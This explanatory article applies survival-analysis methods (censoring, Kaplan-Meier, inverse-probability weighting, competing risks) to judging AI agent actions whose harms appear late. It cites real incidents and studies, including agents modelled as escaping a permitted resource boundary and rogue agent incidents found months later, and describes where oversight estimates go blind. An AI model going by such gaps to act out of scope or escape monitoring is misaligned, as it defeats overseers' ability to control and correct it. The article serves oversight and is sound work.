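# Overseeing AI actions whose consequences arrive late and partially observed

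## Why an early verdict on an AI action can be wrong

An AI agent is a system that acts through software with little human help, for example by editing code, changing settings, moving money or sending messages. Its overseer is the person, team or system that judges these actions and decides what the agent may do next. Overseers normally have to decide early whether to merge the agent's code, whether to let the agent continue and, in training, how much reward to give it. But the consequences of an action can take weeks or months to appear, and overseers never learn of some of them. Lenders, doctors and insurers face the same problem and have developed statistical methods for judging decisions whose outcomes aren't yet known.

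### A change that passed review

Moonwell, a lending service that runs on blockchains, lost money this way in February 2026. One of its core contributors had submitted pull request 578, a proposed code change that someone had to approve before it joined the main code. The commit message listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, as co-author. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's AI reviewer Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, the change passed human review, and the service's voters then approved it with 99.1% in favour.

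The change misconfigured a price oracle, the component that supplies asset prices to the lending contracts. The contracts then priced the token cbETH at $1.12, far below its value. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that automatic liquidations took 1,096 cbETH from users, and OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) puts the loss at $1.78 million. Moonwell needed a vote and a waiting period of five days to correct the oracle, and the liquidations continued in the meantime. Rekt lists a validation fix and some error handling among Claude's contributions, so the co-author line does not show whether the model or the person made the error.

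At Moonwell, at most about two weeks passed between the writing of the code and the loss, since Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* mentions that Opus 4.6 came out that same month. Faults can take much longer to show. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a fix that Microsoft shipped to its gateway servers in July 2026. The fix contained a bug that locked up the servers under a certain kind of load, and it was in production worldwide for more than three months before the November outage. Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with that outage, so the case is evidence about software in general.

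Careful review can also produce a wrong early verdict. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic does not say whether an AI wrote the change, but it later showed the change to two of its models with more of the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so a reviewer with enough skill and context could have found it on the day of review.

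Reviewers often approve an action without seeing the systems it will affect. After outages at the US National Security Agency and several American banks in November 2026, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to botched patches for software flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the software executive Amit Shah on why approval had not helped: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Reviewers also rely on what they believe about whoever wrote the change. The Linux maintainer who posts on the news site LWN as nevets (2025) merged an AI-written patch without noticing that it removed a small performance setting. He thought a colleague had written it, and that colleague would not have removed the setting without saying so.

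*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by AI coding agents for 30 days each and found that 203 of them, or 4.5%, needed a later fix to the specific change the agent had made. Most approvals therefore held up for at least a month. The rest were hard to pick out at the moment of merging, when they looked nearly the same as the others on the four signals compared (time under review, number of commits, amount of rework and number of review comments). These signals don't cover the content of the code, so a careful reader of the code might do better. But many changes have no such reader, since the same paper cites a count in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

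### Late, unfinished and unseen outcomes

An outcome is late when the harm itself takes time to happen. In August 2026, no record could have shown an outage from Microsoft's July fix, because none had happened. Waiting solves this problem, but in the meantime the agent either sits idle or keeps acting while nobody knows how well it is doing.

A record is unfinished if the overseer has to read it before the observation period ends. Whether that happens depends as much on the date of the reading as on the agent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required 30 full days of observation for every merge in their headline rates, so they dropped all merges too close to the end of the data. This removed 67 of Claude Code's 130 merges. But a merge that went 20 days without a fix is still evidence about those first 20 days, so for their curves over time they counted each merge for as long as they had observed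 it.

An outcome is unseen when the harm happens but never enters the record. Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, traces published security flaws back to the commits that introduced them and checks whether an AI tool wrote those commits. It can recognise only tools that left a signature, and can analyse only flaws that somebody has disclosed and publicly fixed. The project won't count a flaw in closed-source code, however long it runs.

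In practice the three overlap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the project's totals, counted by month of disclosure, were 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The March flaws may come from code written long before, so the rise does not by itself show that AI-written code was getting worse. Harm can also be over before it appears in the record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two incidents involving its agents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

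### An invented agent with two versions

In a made-up example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, with version A acting from January to March and version B from April to June. On 30 June the overseer counts the harms found so far and traces each to the month of the action that caused it. An action's age is measured in calendar months, counting the month of the action as month 1. For simplicity, each action causes at most one harm, and every harm is recorded as soon as it happens.

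| Month of action | Version | Harms by age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Found by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| February | A | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 100 | – | 100 |
| March | A | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | – | – | 85 |
| April | B | 15 | 45 | 90 | – | – | – | 90 |
| May | B | 15 | 45 | – | – | – | – | 45 |
| June | B | 15 | – | – | – | – | – | 15 |

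The counts are cumulative, and a dash means the batch had not reached that age by the end of June. Five terms describe what is in the table.

- *Follow-up* is the time between an action and the last moment at which someone checked its consequences. January's actions have six months of follow-up and June's have one.
- *Right-censoring* is the state of a record whose follow-up ended before the event occurred, so that all anyone knows is that the event had not happened by then. Of June's 1,000 actions, 15 have caused harm and 985 are right-censored at one month.
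- The *hazard* is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. After two months 970 of January's actions were still free of harm, and 30 of those caused harm in the third month, which makes a hazard of 30/970, or 3.1%.
- The *survival function* is the share of actions still free of the event at a given age. For January's batch at three months it is 940/1,000, or 94%.
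- *Cumulative incidence* is the share of actions that have had the event by a given age. For the same batch at three months it is 60/1,000, or 6%.

If *T* is the age at which an action causes harm, the hazard at age *t* is *h*(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t* given *T* ≥ *t*), and the survival function is *S*(*t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*). To be harmless at three months, an action must get through each month without causing harm, so *S*(3) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × (1 − *h*(3)). For January that is 0.990 × 0.980 × 0.969, which again gives 0.94. Cumulative incidence is 1 − *S*(*t*), as long as only harm can end an action's record early.

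The overseer's record of each action is a pair of values. In the notation of *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default*, a textbook chapter on credit risk, *T* is the age at which the event occurs, *C* is the age at which follow-up stops, and the record consists of the smaller of the two plus a flag for whether the event occurred. A January action that did harm in its third month is (3, yes). A June action with a clean record so far is (1, no). A "no" at one month is very different evidence from a "no" at six months.

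Time can be measured in steps instead of months. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same definitions to runs of at most 20 steps, where the event is the agent's first "claim", a move that ends the run. A run that reaches step 20 without a claim is right-censored at that step. The mathematics therefore transfers to agents fairly easily, but suitable data are scarce. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that evaluations of agents seldom record what happened at each attempt, and the estimators require that record.

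### What the raw rates compare

Adding up the last column gives Version A 100 + 100 + 85 = 285 harms from 3,000 actions, a rate of 9.5%. Version B has 90 + 45 + 15 = 150 from 3,000, a rate of 5.0%. An overseer who saw only these two rates would probably conclude that the new version had nearly halved the harm, and might therefore give it more freedom.

The conclusion does not follow, because A's actions have had longer to go wrong. A's three batches are six, five and four months old, an average of five months, while B's are three, two and one, an average of two. A single batch's raw rate rises with age even though the actions in it stay the same. January's rose from 1% at the end of January to 10% by the end of May. The gap between 9.5% and 5.0% therefore combines any difference between the versions with the difference in their actions' ages.

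Neither counting censored actions as harmless nor discarding them gives a reliable harm rate. June's batch has 985 censored actions and 15 harmful ones. Counting the censored actions as harmless gives a rate of 1.5%, which is too low unless none of them ever causes harm. Discarding them because their outcomes are unknown leaves only the 15 harmful actions, for a rate of 100%. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default* describes the same two errors in loan data, where one makes the estimated rate of bad loans too low and the other makes it too high. A fair comparison has to use each action for exactly as long as someone watched it, and estimating B's final rate also requires a projection.

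### Why lenders met the problem early

A loan granted today may default in two years, but the bank has to keep lending in the meantime. *Estimating Long-Term Impact from Short-Term Outcomes* (2024) points out that even for a 12-month loan, the lender knows the total loss only after the loan matures, though signs of trouble usually appear within the first few months, in time to change the criteria for new borrowers. Lenders usually count a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days overdue, so loans granted in the past three months show no defaults, whatever their quality. They therefore group loans into vintages, batches that began in the same period, and track each batch's age. Lenders also adopted survival analysis, which biostatisticians had developed for studies that ended before every patient's outcome was known. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default* cites applications to consumer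 credit from as early as 1992.

### Why long-horizon agents make it harder

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that works toward a goal through many steps, or over days or months. Its later actions build on its earlier ones, whereas one borrower's default seldom changes the terms of the next borrower's loan. For example, a poor choice of database layout may cause harm through a later change that was reasonable in itself, and it is then unclear which action to attribute the harm to.

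Software projects show some of this dependence. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 open-source projects and found that agents made nearly half of the later changes and deletions to agent-written lines. When the share of agent-written code in a project was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. Something else about those months could explain this association. Still, it is a reason to doubt the invented example's assumption that 1,000 actions by one agent amount to 1,000 separate trials.

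Agents are also replaced before the records of their actions are complete. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. In the invented example, version A runs for three months, but the harm from its January actions takes five months to appear in full. When B replaces it, even A's oldest batch has shown only 60 of its 100 harms. An overseer who waits for complete records will therefore always be judging a version that is no longer in use.

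An agent can also change while its version name stays the same. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and on 7 April it reversed this after complaints. The idle-session bug was introduced and fixed within roughly the same weeks, and a third change, to the agent's instructions, followed on 16 April. Each affected different users at different times, and the combined effect looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline that was hard at first to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback.

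## Estimating how often harm follows when most records are unfinished

An overseer who can't wait for complete records can still estimate a harm rate from incomplete ones. The standard estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, needs only division and multiplication. The result depends on what the overseer chose beforehand to count and on why some records stopped early.

### Event, clock and unit

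The overseer first has to define which event counts as harm. For a code change it could be an outage, a financial loss or any later fix, and each choice gives a different rate. The overseer also has to decide how to treat near misses. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* models an agent that makes a series of attempts, some of them outside its permitted set of resources. The run continues if the boundary blocks such an attempt, but ends and counts as an escape if the attempt has an effect outside the permitted set. An overseer who counted blocked attempts as harm would get a higher rate from the same log.

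Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, assume that an initial event marks the start of each item's lifetime. For a code change, this could be when the agent writes it, when someone approves it or when it goes live. Moonwell's change could not hurt anyone until the voters had approved it. If the lifetime starts when the agent writes the change, every record begins with a period in which harm was impossible, and the early hazard looks lower than it is.

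Records can also start late. Suppose an overseer begins monitoring in March and adds the January actions that are still in place. Any January action that did harm and disappeared before March is missing from that list. The overseer should therefore count the remaining ones as under observation only from their third month, which Kaplan and Meier's method allows.

The last choice is whether to measure the rate per run or per attempt. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of about 20 attempts each and escapes its boundary in 5 of them. The rate is 5% per run and about 0.25% per attempt. Both figures are correct, but comparing two agents is misleading if one rate is per run and the other is per attempt, or if both are per run and one agent makes many more attempts in each run.

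### Dropping unfinished records, or counting them as harmless

In the invented example, the overseer wants to know what share of version B's actions do harm within three months. By 30 June, 150 of B's 3,000 actions have done harm. Another 910, all from April, have done none in three full months. The other 1,940, from May and June, have done no harm so far, but their records are unfinished.

Counting the unfinished records as harmless gives 150/3,000, or 5.0%. Dropping them gives 150/1,060, or 14.2%. The correct figure for this example is 9.0%, so the first method is too low and the second too high, as with June's batch alone. Dropping unfinished records makes the estimate too high because it removes only records with no observed harm. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* describes the general mechanism. The later an event happens, the more likely follow-up is to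 end first, so the remaining records contain too many early events.

Kaplan and Meier give an example with an even larger error. A laboratory wants to know what share of items last two years. It starts testing 100 items at the beginning of 1955, and 30 survive the year. It then adds 1,000 new items, of which 250 survive 1956, along with 15 of the 30 older items. If the laboratory drops the 250 new survivors because they have been tested for only one year, it counts 15 two-year survivors and 835 failures, a survival rate of 1.8%. Kaplan and Meier call this result absurd, and their own method gives 12.7%.

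An overseer can safely drop records by dropping whole batches. If the overseer removes every May and June action, including the harmful ones, April's batch remains, with 90 harms in 1,000 actions, or 9.0%. This works because the overseer removes actions by date, regardless of outcome. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did the same when they required 30 days of observation for every merge. The drawback is that the estimate uses only a third of B's actions.

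Medicine has a well-known case of the opposite error. In 1894 the surgeon William Halsted published the histories of his first 50 breast-cancer operations. Nineteen of the women had died, which gives a crude survival rate of 62%, but the last operation was only about a month before follow-up ended. Stalpers and Kaplan (2018), in *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, reanalysed the data with the Kaplan-Meier method and found that only 41% survived more than three years. They also note that the statistician Major Greenwood had described the direction of both errors by 1926.

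### Forecasting questions that could resolve only one way

Researchers who test AI forecasters have made the mistake of dropping unfinished records. Waiting for new events can take months or years, so they often run backtests, which ask the model to answer already resolved questions as if from an earlier date. So far, a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can only have resolved as "yes", because a "no" has to wait until 2030 as long as the event remains possible. A test set of resolved questions therefore includes the "yes" cases and leaves out the pending ones. A forecaster that knows how the set was built can answer these questions correctly without forecasting.

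*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in existing test sets. One set contained only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had, like that one, resolved early and so needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. The bias can also favour "no". For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes".

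Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer to it. This is the same rule as dropping whole batches, and it also shrinks the data. They show that a forecaster could have exploited the flaw, but they don't prove that it inflated any published score.

An overseer would repeat the mistake by testing a risk predictor only on actions whose three-month outcome is known. Of B's May and June actions, only the 60 that did harm have a known outcome, so a predictor could score perfectly on those two months by calling every action harmful. Incident reports are a risky source of test cases for a similar reason. Journalists seldom report that something didn't happen when nobody expected it to, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions written from news articles.

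### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

Kaplan and Meier estimate the chance of getting through each month without harm, using every action that was under observation during that month, and then multiply these chances. An action taken in June therefore contributes to the estimate for the first month even though it provides no data for the third.

Let *n*(*t*) be the number of actions still under observation and free of harm at the start of month *t*, and *d*(*t*) the number that do harm during that month. The estimated hazard is *d*(*t*)/*n*(*t*), and the estimated survival function is

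*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*(1)/*n*(1)) × (1 − *d*(2)/*n*(2)) × … × (1 − *d*(*t*)/*n*(*t*)).

These hazards also make the observed record most probable. The probability that an action does harm in month 3 is (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × *h*(3). The probability that an action stays clean through two months of follow-up is (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)). When the overseer multiplies these probabilities across all actions, month *t* contributes one factor of *h*(*t*) for each of its *d*(*t*) harms and one factor of 1 − *h*(*t*) for each of the *n*(*t*) − *d*(*t*) actions that got through the month without harm. The product is largest when each *h*(*t*) equals *d*(*t*)/*n*(*t*). The overseer doesn't have to assume a shape for the hazard curve, which can rise, fall or do both.

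For version B the calculation runs as follows.

| Month of age | Under observation and harm-free at the start | Harms in the month | Hazard | Still harm-free at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 45 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 1,970 | 60 | 3.0% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 955 | 45 | 4.7% | 91.0% |

The second column shrinks because some actions do harm and others are too recent to have a record for the next month. Between the first month and the second, 45 actions leave because they did harm and 985 because they date from June. Between the second and the third, 60 leave because of harm and 955 because they date from May. The share still free of harm at three months is 0.985 × 0.970 × 0.953, or 91.0%, so 9.0% of B's actions do harm by then.

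The same calculation for version A uses hazards of 30/3,000, 60/2,970 and 90/2,910, and gives 6.0%. At equal ages, B does 50% more harm than A, although B appeared to nearly halve the harm when only the raw rates were compared.

April's batch alone also gave 9.0%, because the three batches in this example follow the same pattern. Adding May and June makes the estimate more precise. Kaplan and Meier estimate the variance of *S*(*t*) as *S*(*t*)² times the sum, over the months, of *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)). If the actions are independent, B's 9.0% has a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 10.5%, compared with 7.2% to 10.8% from April alone. A's interval is about 5.2% to 6.8%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan and Meier also define an effective sample size, which is about 1,360 for B, so its 3,000 partly observed actions give about as precise an estimate as 1,360 actions observed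 for all three months. If one bad design choice can cause several harms, the actions aren't independent and the true intervals are wider.

No B action has reached a fourth month, so B's hazard after month three can't be estimated from its record. When the longest record is censored, Kaplan and Meier leave the survival estimate undefined beyond it and note only that the true value lies between zero and the last estimate. The share of B actions that have done harm by month five could therefore be anything from 9% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption, for example that B's harms will appear on the same schedule as A's.

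The estimate for the third month also needs some caution, because it comes entirely from April's actions and assumes that May's and June's will behave the same way in their third month. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique that changed five years before the analysis, so the records longer than five years describe only the old technique. The same problem arises if an agent's developer changes its default settings in May. The overseer can look for such a change by comparing batches at ages they have all reached. Each of B's three batches had 15 harms in its first month, so there is no sign of a change.

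### When reviewers withdraw the riskiest actions

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that an action whose follow-up has ended carries the same future risk as the actions still under observation. This is reasonable for June's actions, since their follow-up is short only because the overseer read the records on 30 June. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default* treats the assumption as safe when follow-up on a loan ends at an equivalent cutoff date, but less safe when the lender closes the loan, because the lender may have acted on information missing from the data.

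Overseers of agents often cut records short by rolling back a change that looks suspicious or stopping a run. This causes informative censoring, which means that the censoring is related to the risk itself. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a clinical equivalent. Patients whose treatment isn't working are more likely to stop it, and also more likely to move to another hospital, where the study loses track of them.

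Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 50 risky and 50 safe. Reviewers withdraw 25 of the risky ones before they can do harm. Of the 25 risky actions that remain, 10 do harm, and none of the safe ones do. If the withdrawn actions were like the risky ones that stayed, 40% of them would have done harm too. Without the reviewers, 20 of the 100 actions would then have done harm, a rate of 20%. Dropping the withdrawn actions gives 10/75, or 13.3%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is also 13.3%, since 75 actions were under observation when the harms occurred.

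The overseer can't detect this error from dates alone. Kaplan and Meier point out that if the analyst knows only when each record ended and whether it ended in the event, a model in which events and censoring are independent will always fit. In the example, the record of times and harms could have been the same if reviewers had withdrawn 25 actions at random. To tell the two situations apart, the overseer needs to know something about the actions, such as which ones were risky.

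Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting uses that knowledge to make each action still in view also represent similar actions that are no longer in view. A risky action had a 1 in 2 chance of staying in view, so each one that stayed counts twice. Every safe action stayed, so each counts once. The weighted harm rate is (10 × 2)/(25 × 2 + 50 × 1) = 20/100, or 20%.

Real withdrawals happen over weeks and depend on more than one label. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* sets out the calculation for clinical trials with repeated visits, which also applies to monthly checks of an agent's actions. The analyst models the chance that a participant leaves at each visit, given what was known by then. The analyst then multiplies the chances of staying at each visit so far to get the probability that the participant is still under observation, and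 the weight is one divided by that probability. An action with a 20% chance of withdrawal in each of three months has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% chance of remaining, so its weight is about 1.95.

The weights help only if they differ between actions. *Informative Censoring*, an article about estimating COVID-19 deaths from hospital data, illustrates the method with 100 patients, 80 of whom leave hospital alive before day 30. Each of the 20 who remain counts five times. But this multiplies both the deaths and the patients at risk by five, so the death rate doesn't change. The full method corrects the rate by giving each patient a weight based on that patient's own chance of staying.

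The 20% is the rate of harm the agent would have caused if nobody had withdrawn anything. An overseer who is considering removing the review needs this rate. With the review in place, 10 of the 100 actions did harm, so the correct rate for the agent and its reviewers together is 10%. This rate needs no adjustment for withdrawals, because here a withdrawal is a competing event, meaning an ending that prevents the harm.

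The weighted figure assumes that the withdrawn risky actions resembled the ones that stayed. An overseer who doubts this can calculate worst-case bounds. The rate without review is 10/100, or 10%, if none of the 25 withdrawn actions would have done harm, and 35/100, or 35%, if all of them would have. The gap between the bounds equals the share of actions withdrawn, so the bounds are most useful when few actions are withdrawn. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default* suggests a narrower range, which assumes that censored borrowers default at between half and twice the estimated rate. Here the estimated rate for risky actions is 40%, so between 20% and 80% of the withdrawn ones would have done harm, and the overall rate would be between 15% and 30%.

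### When the weights fail

Weights can correct only for differences that somebody recorded. Suppose the reviewers could tell which risky actions were the worst and withdrew those, so that 20 of the 25 they withdrew would have done harm. The true rate without review is then 30%, but the weighted estimate is still 20% because the log contains only the label "risky". This error grows as reviewers rely more on information that isn't in the log, which is a good reason to have them record why they withdrew each action.

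The method also requires that some risky actions remain under observation. If reviewers withdraw all 50, there are none left to weight. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* notes that a larger sample cannot fix this when some kinds of participant are certain to leave. The estimate becomes unreliable well before every risky action is withdrawn. If only one remains, it counts 50 times, and the estimated rate is 50% if it does harm and 0% if it doesn't.

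Even if an overseer randomly assigns tasks to two agent versions, so that both face equally difficult work, the riskiest tasks may still have little follow-up. Tenkorang, Duah and Nyarko (2026), in *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis*, study comparisons of the average event-free time up to a fixed limit. They prove that, even in a randomized comparison where every group has some chance of remaining in view, follow-up can be so thin that the theoretical limit on precision becomes infinite. The error then may not shrink at the usual rate as data are added. Their remedy gives less weight to groups with weak follow-up. In simulations, it was much more stable than ordinary weighting when follow-up deteriorated, and made little difference when follow-up was adequate. For an overseer, this remedy would have a serious drawback, because the result would mostly describe the kinds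 of action that reviewers tend to leave alone.

*Survival Analysis with Limited Overlap and Censoring Distribution Shift* (Krishnamoorthy, Tjandra and colleagues, 2026) examines censoring caused by interventions, which is probably the closest medical parallel to an overseer's withdrawals. One example is the time until labour begins on its own. Doctors induce labour or schedule a caesarean for particular kinds of patient, so the women whose natural timing is known don't represent the others. When clinical policy changes, different kinds of patient receive interventions, and weights estimated under the old policy are wrong for new patients. An overseer who tightens the withdrawal rules after an incident creates the same shift.

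CWITE learns from censored patients who were probably close to the event when the intervention came. For women similar to the censored ones, it reduced the average error in the predicted time of labour from 7.82 days to 6.50, though the 95% intervals overlap somewhat. For women similar to the uncensored ones, the error was about the same as before (6.50 days against 6.63). It is doubtful that this would work for agents, because pregnancy has a roughly known length, so an induction is usually near the natural date, whereas a suspicious code change might have done harm the next day, a year later or never.

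When harm would be small and reversible, an overseer can avoid some of these problems by leaving a random sample of suspicious actions in place. The overseer then knows exactly how likely each action is to remain under observation, and that probability is never zero. When harm could be severe, leaving suspicious actions in place would be irresponsible, so the overseer has to rely on the bounds.

### Survival curves for language-model agents

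Two studies from September 2026, by the same three researchers, fitted Kaplan-Meier curves to the behaviour of language-model agents. Both are based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, which represent minutes, the agent either waits or says that it eats the marshmallow. Eating earns one point and ends the run, and waiting to the end earns two. The event measured by the Kaplan-Meier curves is the agent's first decision to eat.

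*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 agent runs from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The runs varied in whether an agent could see what its peers did, what age and level of craving its instructions gave it, and whether it had to question itself before answering. Overall, 24.1% of the agents gave in. The hazard was 12.5% at the first decision and averaged less than 1% per step afterwards. The completion rate of 75.9% would have hidden this pattern, which matters to an overseer deciding when to watch most closely.

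*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* extended the design to eight models and 84,540 runs. Averaged over the experimental conditions, 17.6% of agents took the early reward. About a third of those, or 6.2% of all agents, took it at the first step. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard that stayed nearly flat over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one early and one late period of risk. A test that stopped after five steps would have missed the late failures of the last two models.

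Some of the first study's findings did not hold across the larger set of models. In the first study, agents that could not see their peers had 22% lower odds of giving in at each step, but in the eight-model study peers made almost no difference. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of giving in by 42% in the first study and by only 10% in the second. Instructions to act as a child had one of the largest effects in both studies. When Manakina and colleagues removed the age and craving instructions, nearly every agent waited to the end. The rates therefore reflect the roles the researchers assigned at least as much as any stable property of the models.

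These studies show that researchers can apply survival methods to agents, but they don't test how those methods handle follow-up that ends early, which is what overseers need most. Every run either ended in the event or reached the same final step, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is identical to the plain share of agents still waiting. The event, eating an imaginary marshmallow, is also harmless and visible as soon as it happens. Both papers acknowledge that a choice between two fixed answers is far simpler than real deployment.

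### Censoring mistakes by AI research agents

Overseers may well hand these calculations to an AI, so it matters how often AI systems get them wrong. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI research agents on 15 medical prediction tasks, with up to 12 hours per attempt. Seven of the tasks involved predicting survival from data with censored patients. The agents produced 79 valid submissions for these seven tasks, and a code review found that eight of them handled censoring incorrectly.

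Most final predictions averaged several models, and the errors affected some of the models in each average. In three submissions, a model treated censored patients as dead. In two others, a model kept counting them as survivors after they had left observation. The remaining three used faulty censoring weights. Two of those used data from a US health survey where a person's length of follow-up depended entirely on their survey round. The agent left the survey round out when calculating the weights, and in at least one of the two submissions, predicted survival for some rounds fell to between 10% and 30%.

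All eight submissions still scored higher than Zhou and colleagues' simple baseline model. The score measured how well a submission ranked patients by risk, and a ranking can be good even if every probability is far too high. Some methods use this property deliberately. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) trains a language model to compare two patients at a time. A patient who died at five years died before one who was still alive at eight, even if nobody knows what happened to the second patient later. Comparing pairs avoids much of the difficulty with censoring, but it directly produces a ranking, and an overseer who has to decide whether 9% of actions do harm needs a rate.

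The agents did worse on rates than on rankings. Zhou and colleagues found that the average gap between predicted and observed survival was 0.076 for OpenAI's Codex and 0.061 for Autoresearch, a version of Codex that tests one change at a time, compared with 0.027 for the baseline. This may be partly because the instructions asked only for a good ranking. In a separate experiment on hospital readmissions, which had no censoring, Zhou and colleagues added accurate probabilities to the stated goal. The average gap fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the ranking was as good as before.

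The choice of model mattered too. Most experiments used Qwen3.8 Flash, but when Codex ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, its average gap across all 15 tasks fell from 0.086 to 0.029 with almost no change in the ranking score. An overseer can't tell from a good ranking score which kind of analysis an AI has produced, but can check by running the AI's code on invented data with a known answer. On version B's records, correct code returns 9.0% at three months. Code that counts unfinished records as harmless returns 5.0%, and code that drops them returns 14.2%.

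## Agent runs that can end in several ways

In the marshmallow experiments, an agent could end its run early in only one way. An agent doing real work can finish the task, stop safely because the task is impossible or needs a human decision, or do something that takes effect outside its permitted scope. It can also run out of budget by using up its allowed attempts before any of these happens. If an overseer records only whether each run went out of scope, a run that stopped safely looks the same as one that ran out of budget, even though the latter might have gone out of scope with a few more attempts.

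### Early repayment and open loans

A borrower who repays a loan early can no longer default on it. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (Lautier, Pozdnyakov and Yan, 2022) tracked 58,118 American used-car loans. When the data ended, borrowers had defaulted on 37% of the loans and repaid 40%, and the other 23% were still open.

The open loans are right-censored, while the repaid ones have had a competing event. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that the event of interest may still happen after censoring but can never happen after a competing event. *A Bayesian approach to modeling mortgage default and prepayment* (2017) treats an active mortgage as censored for both default and early repayment, since either could still come first. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (Botha and Verster,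 2025) lists write-offs and restructured loans as other endings, which also rule out a default and reduce the number of loans still at risk.

A run that ends because the agent finishes or stops safely can no longer fail, just as a loan repaid early can no longer default. If the run exhausts its budget instead, we don't know how it would have ended, as with a loan that is still open.

### Why censoring a competing event overstates the risk

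Suppose an overseer gives an agent 1,000 runs with a budget of two attempts each.

| Attempt | Runs at the start | Finish | Stop safely | Go out of scope | Still going at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

The agent went out of scope in 200 of the 1,000 runs, or 20%. An overseer who uses the Kaplan-Meier estimator and treats finished and safely stopped runs as censored gets 28%. The hazards at the first and second attempts are 100/1,000 and 100/500, which gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28. This method treats the 400 runs that finished or stopped at the first attempt as if they had gone on to a second, where 20% of them went out of scope. That adds 80 hypothetical out-of-scope runs to the 200 real ones.

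The same method gives 51% for finishing and 19% for stopping safely. The three estimates add up to 98%, although only 80% of the runs had ended. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, describe this overestimate as a general result that holds even when the competing events are independent. The 28% is the estimate for a hypothetical agent that can neither finish nor stop safely.

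The two hazards are correct, but the method combines them incorrectly. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, set out a correct calculation in two steps. The analyst first finds the share of runs that have not yet ended in any way before each attempt, here 100% and 50%, then multiplies each share by that attempt's hazard for the event of interest and adds the results. This gives 1.00 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20, or 20%. Statisticians call this the Aalen-Johansen estimator.

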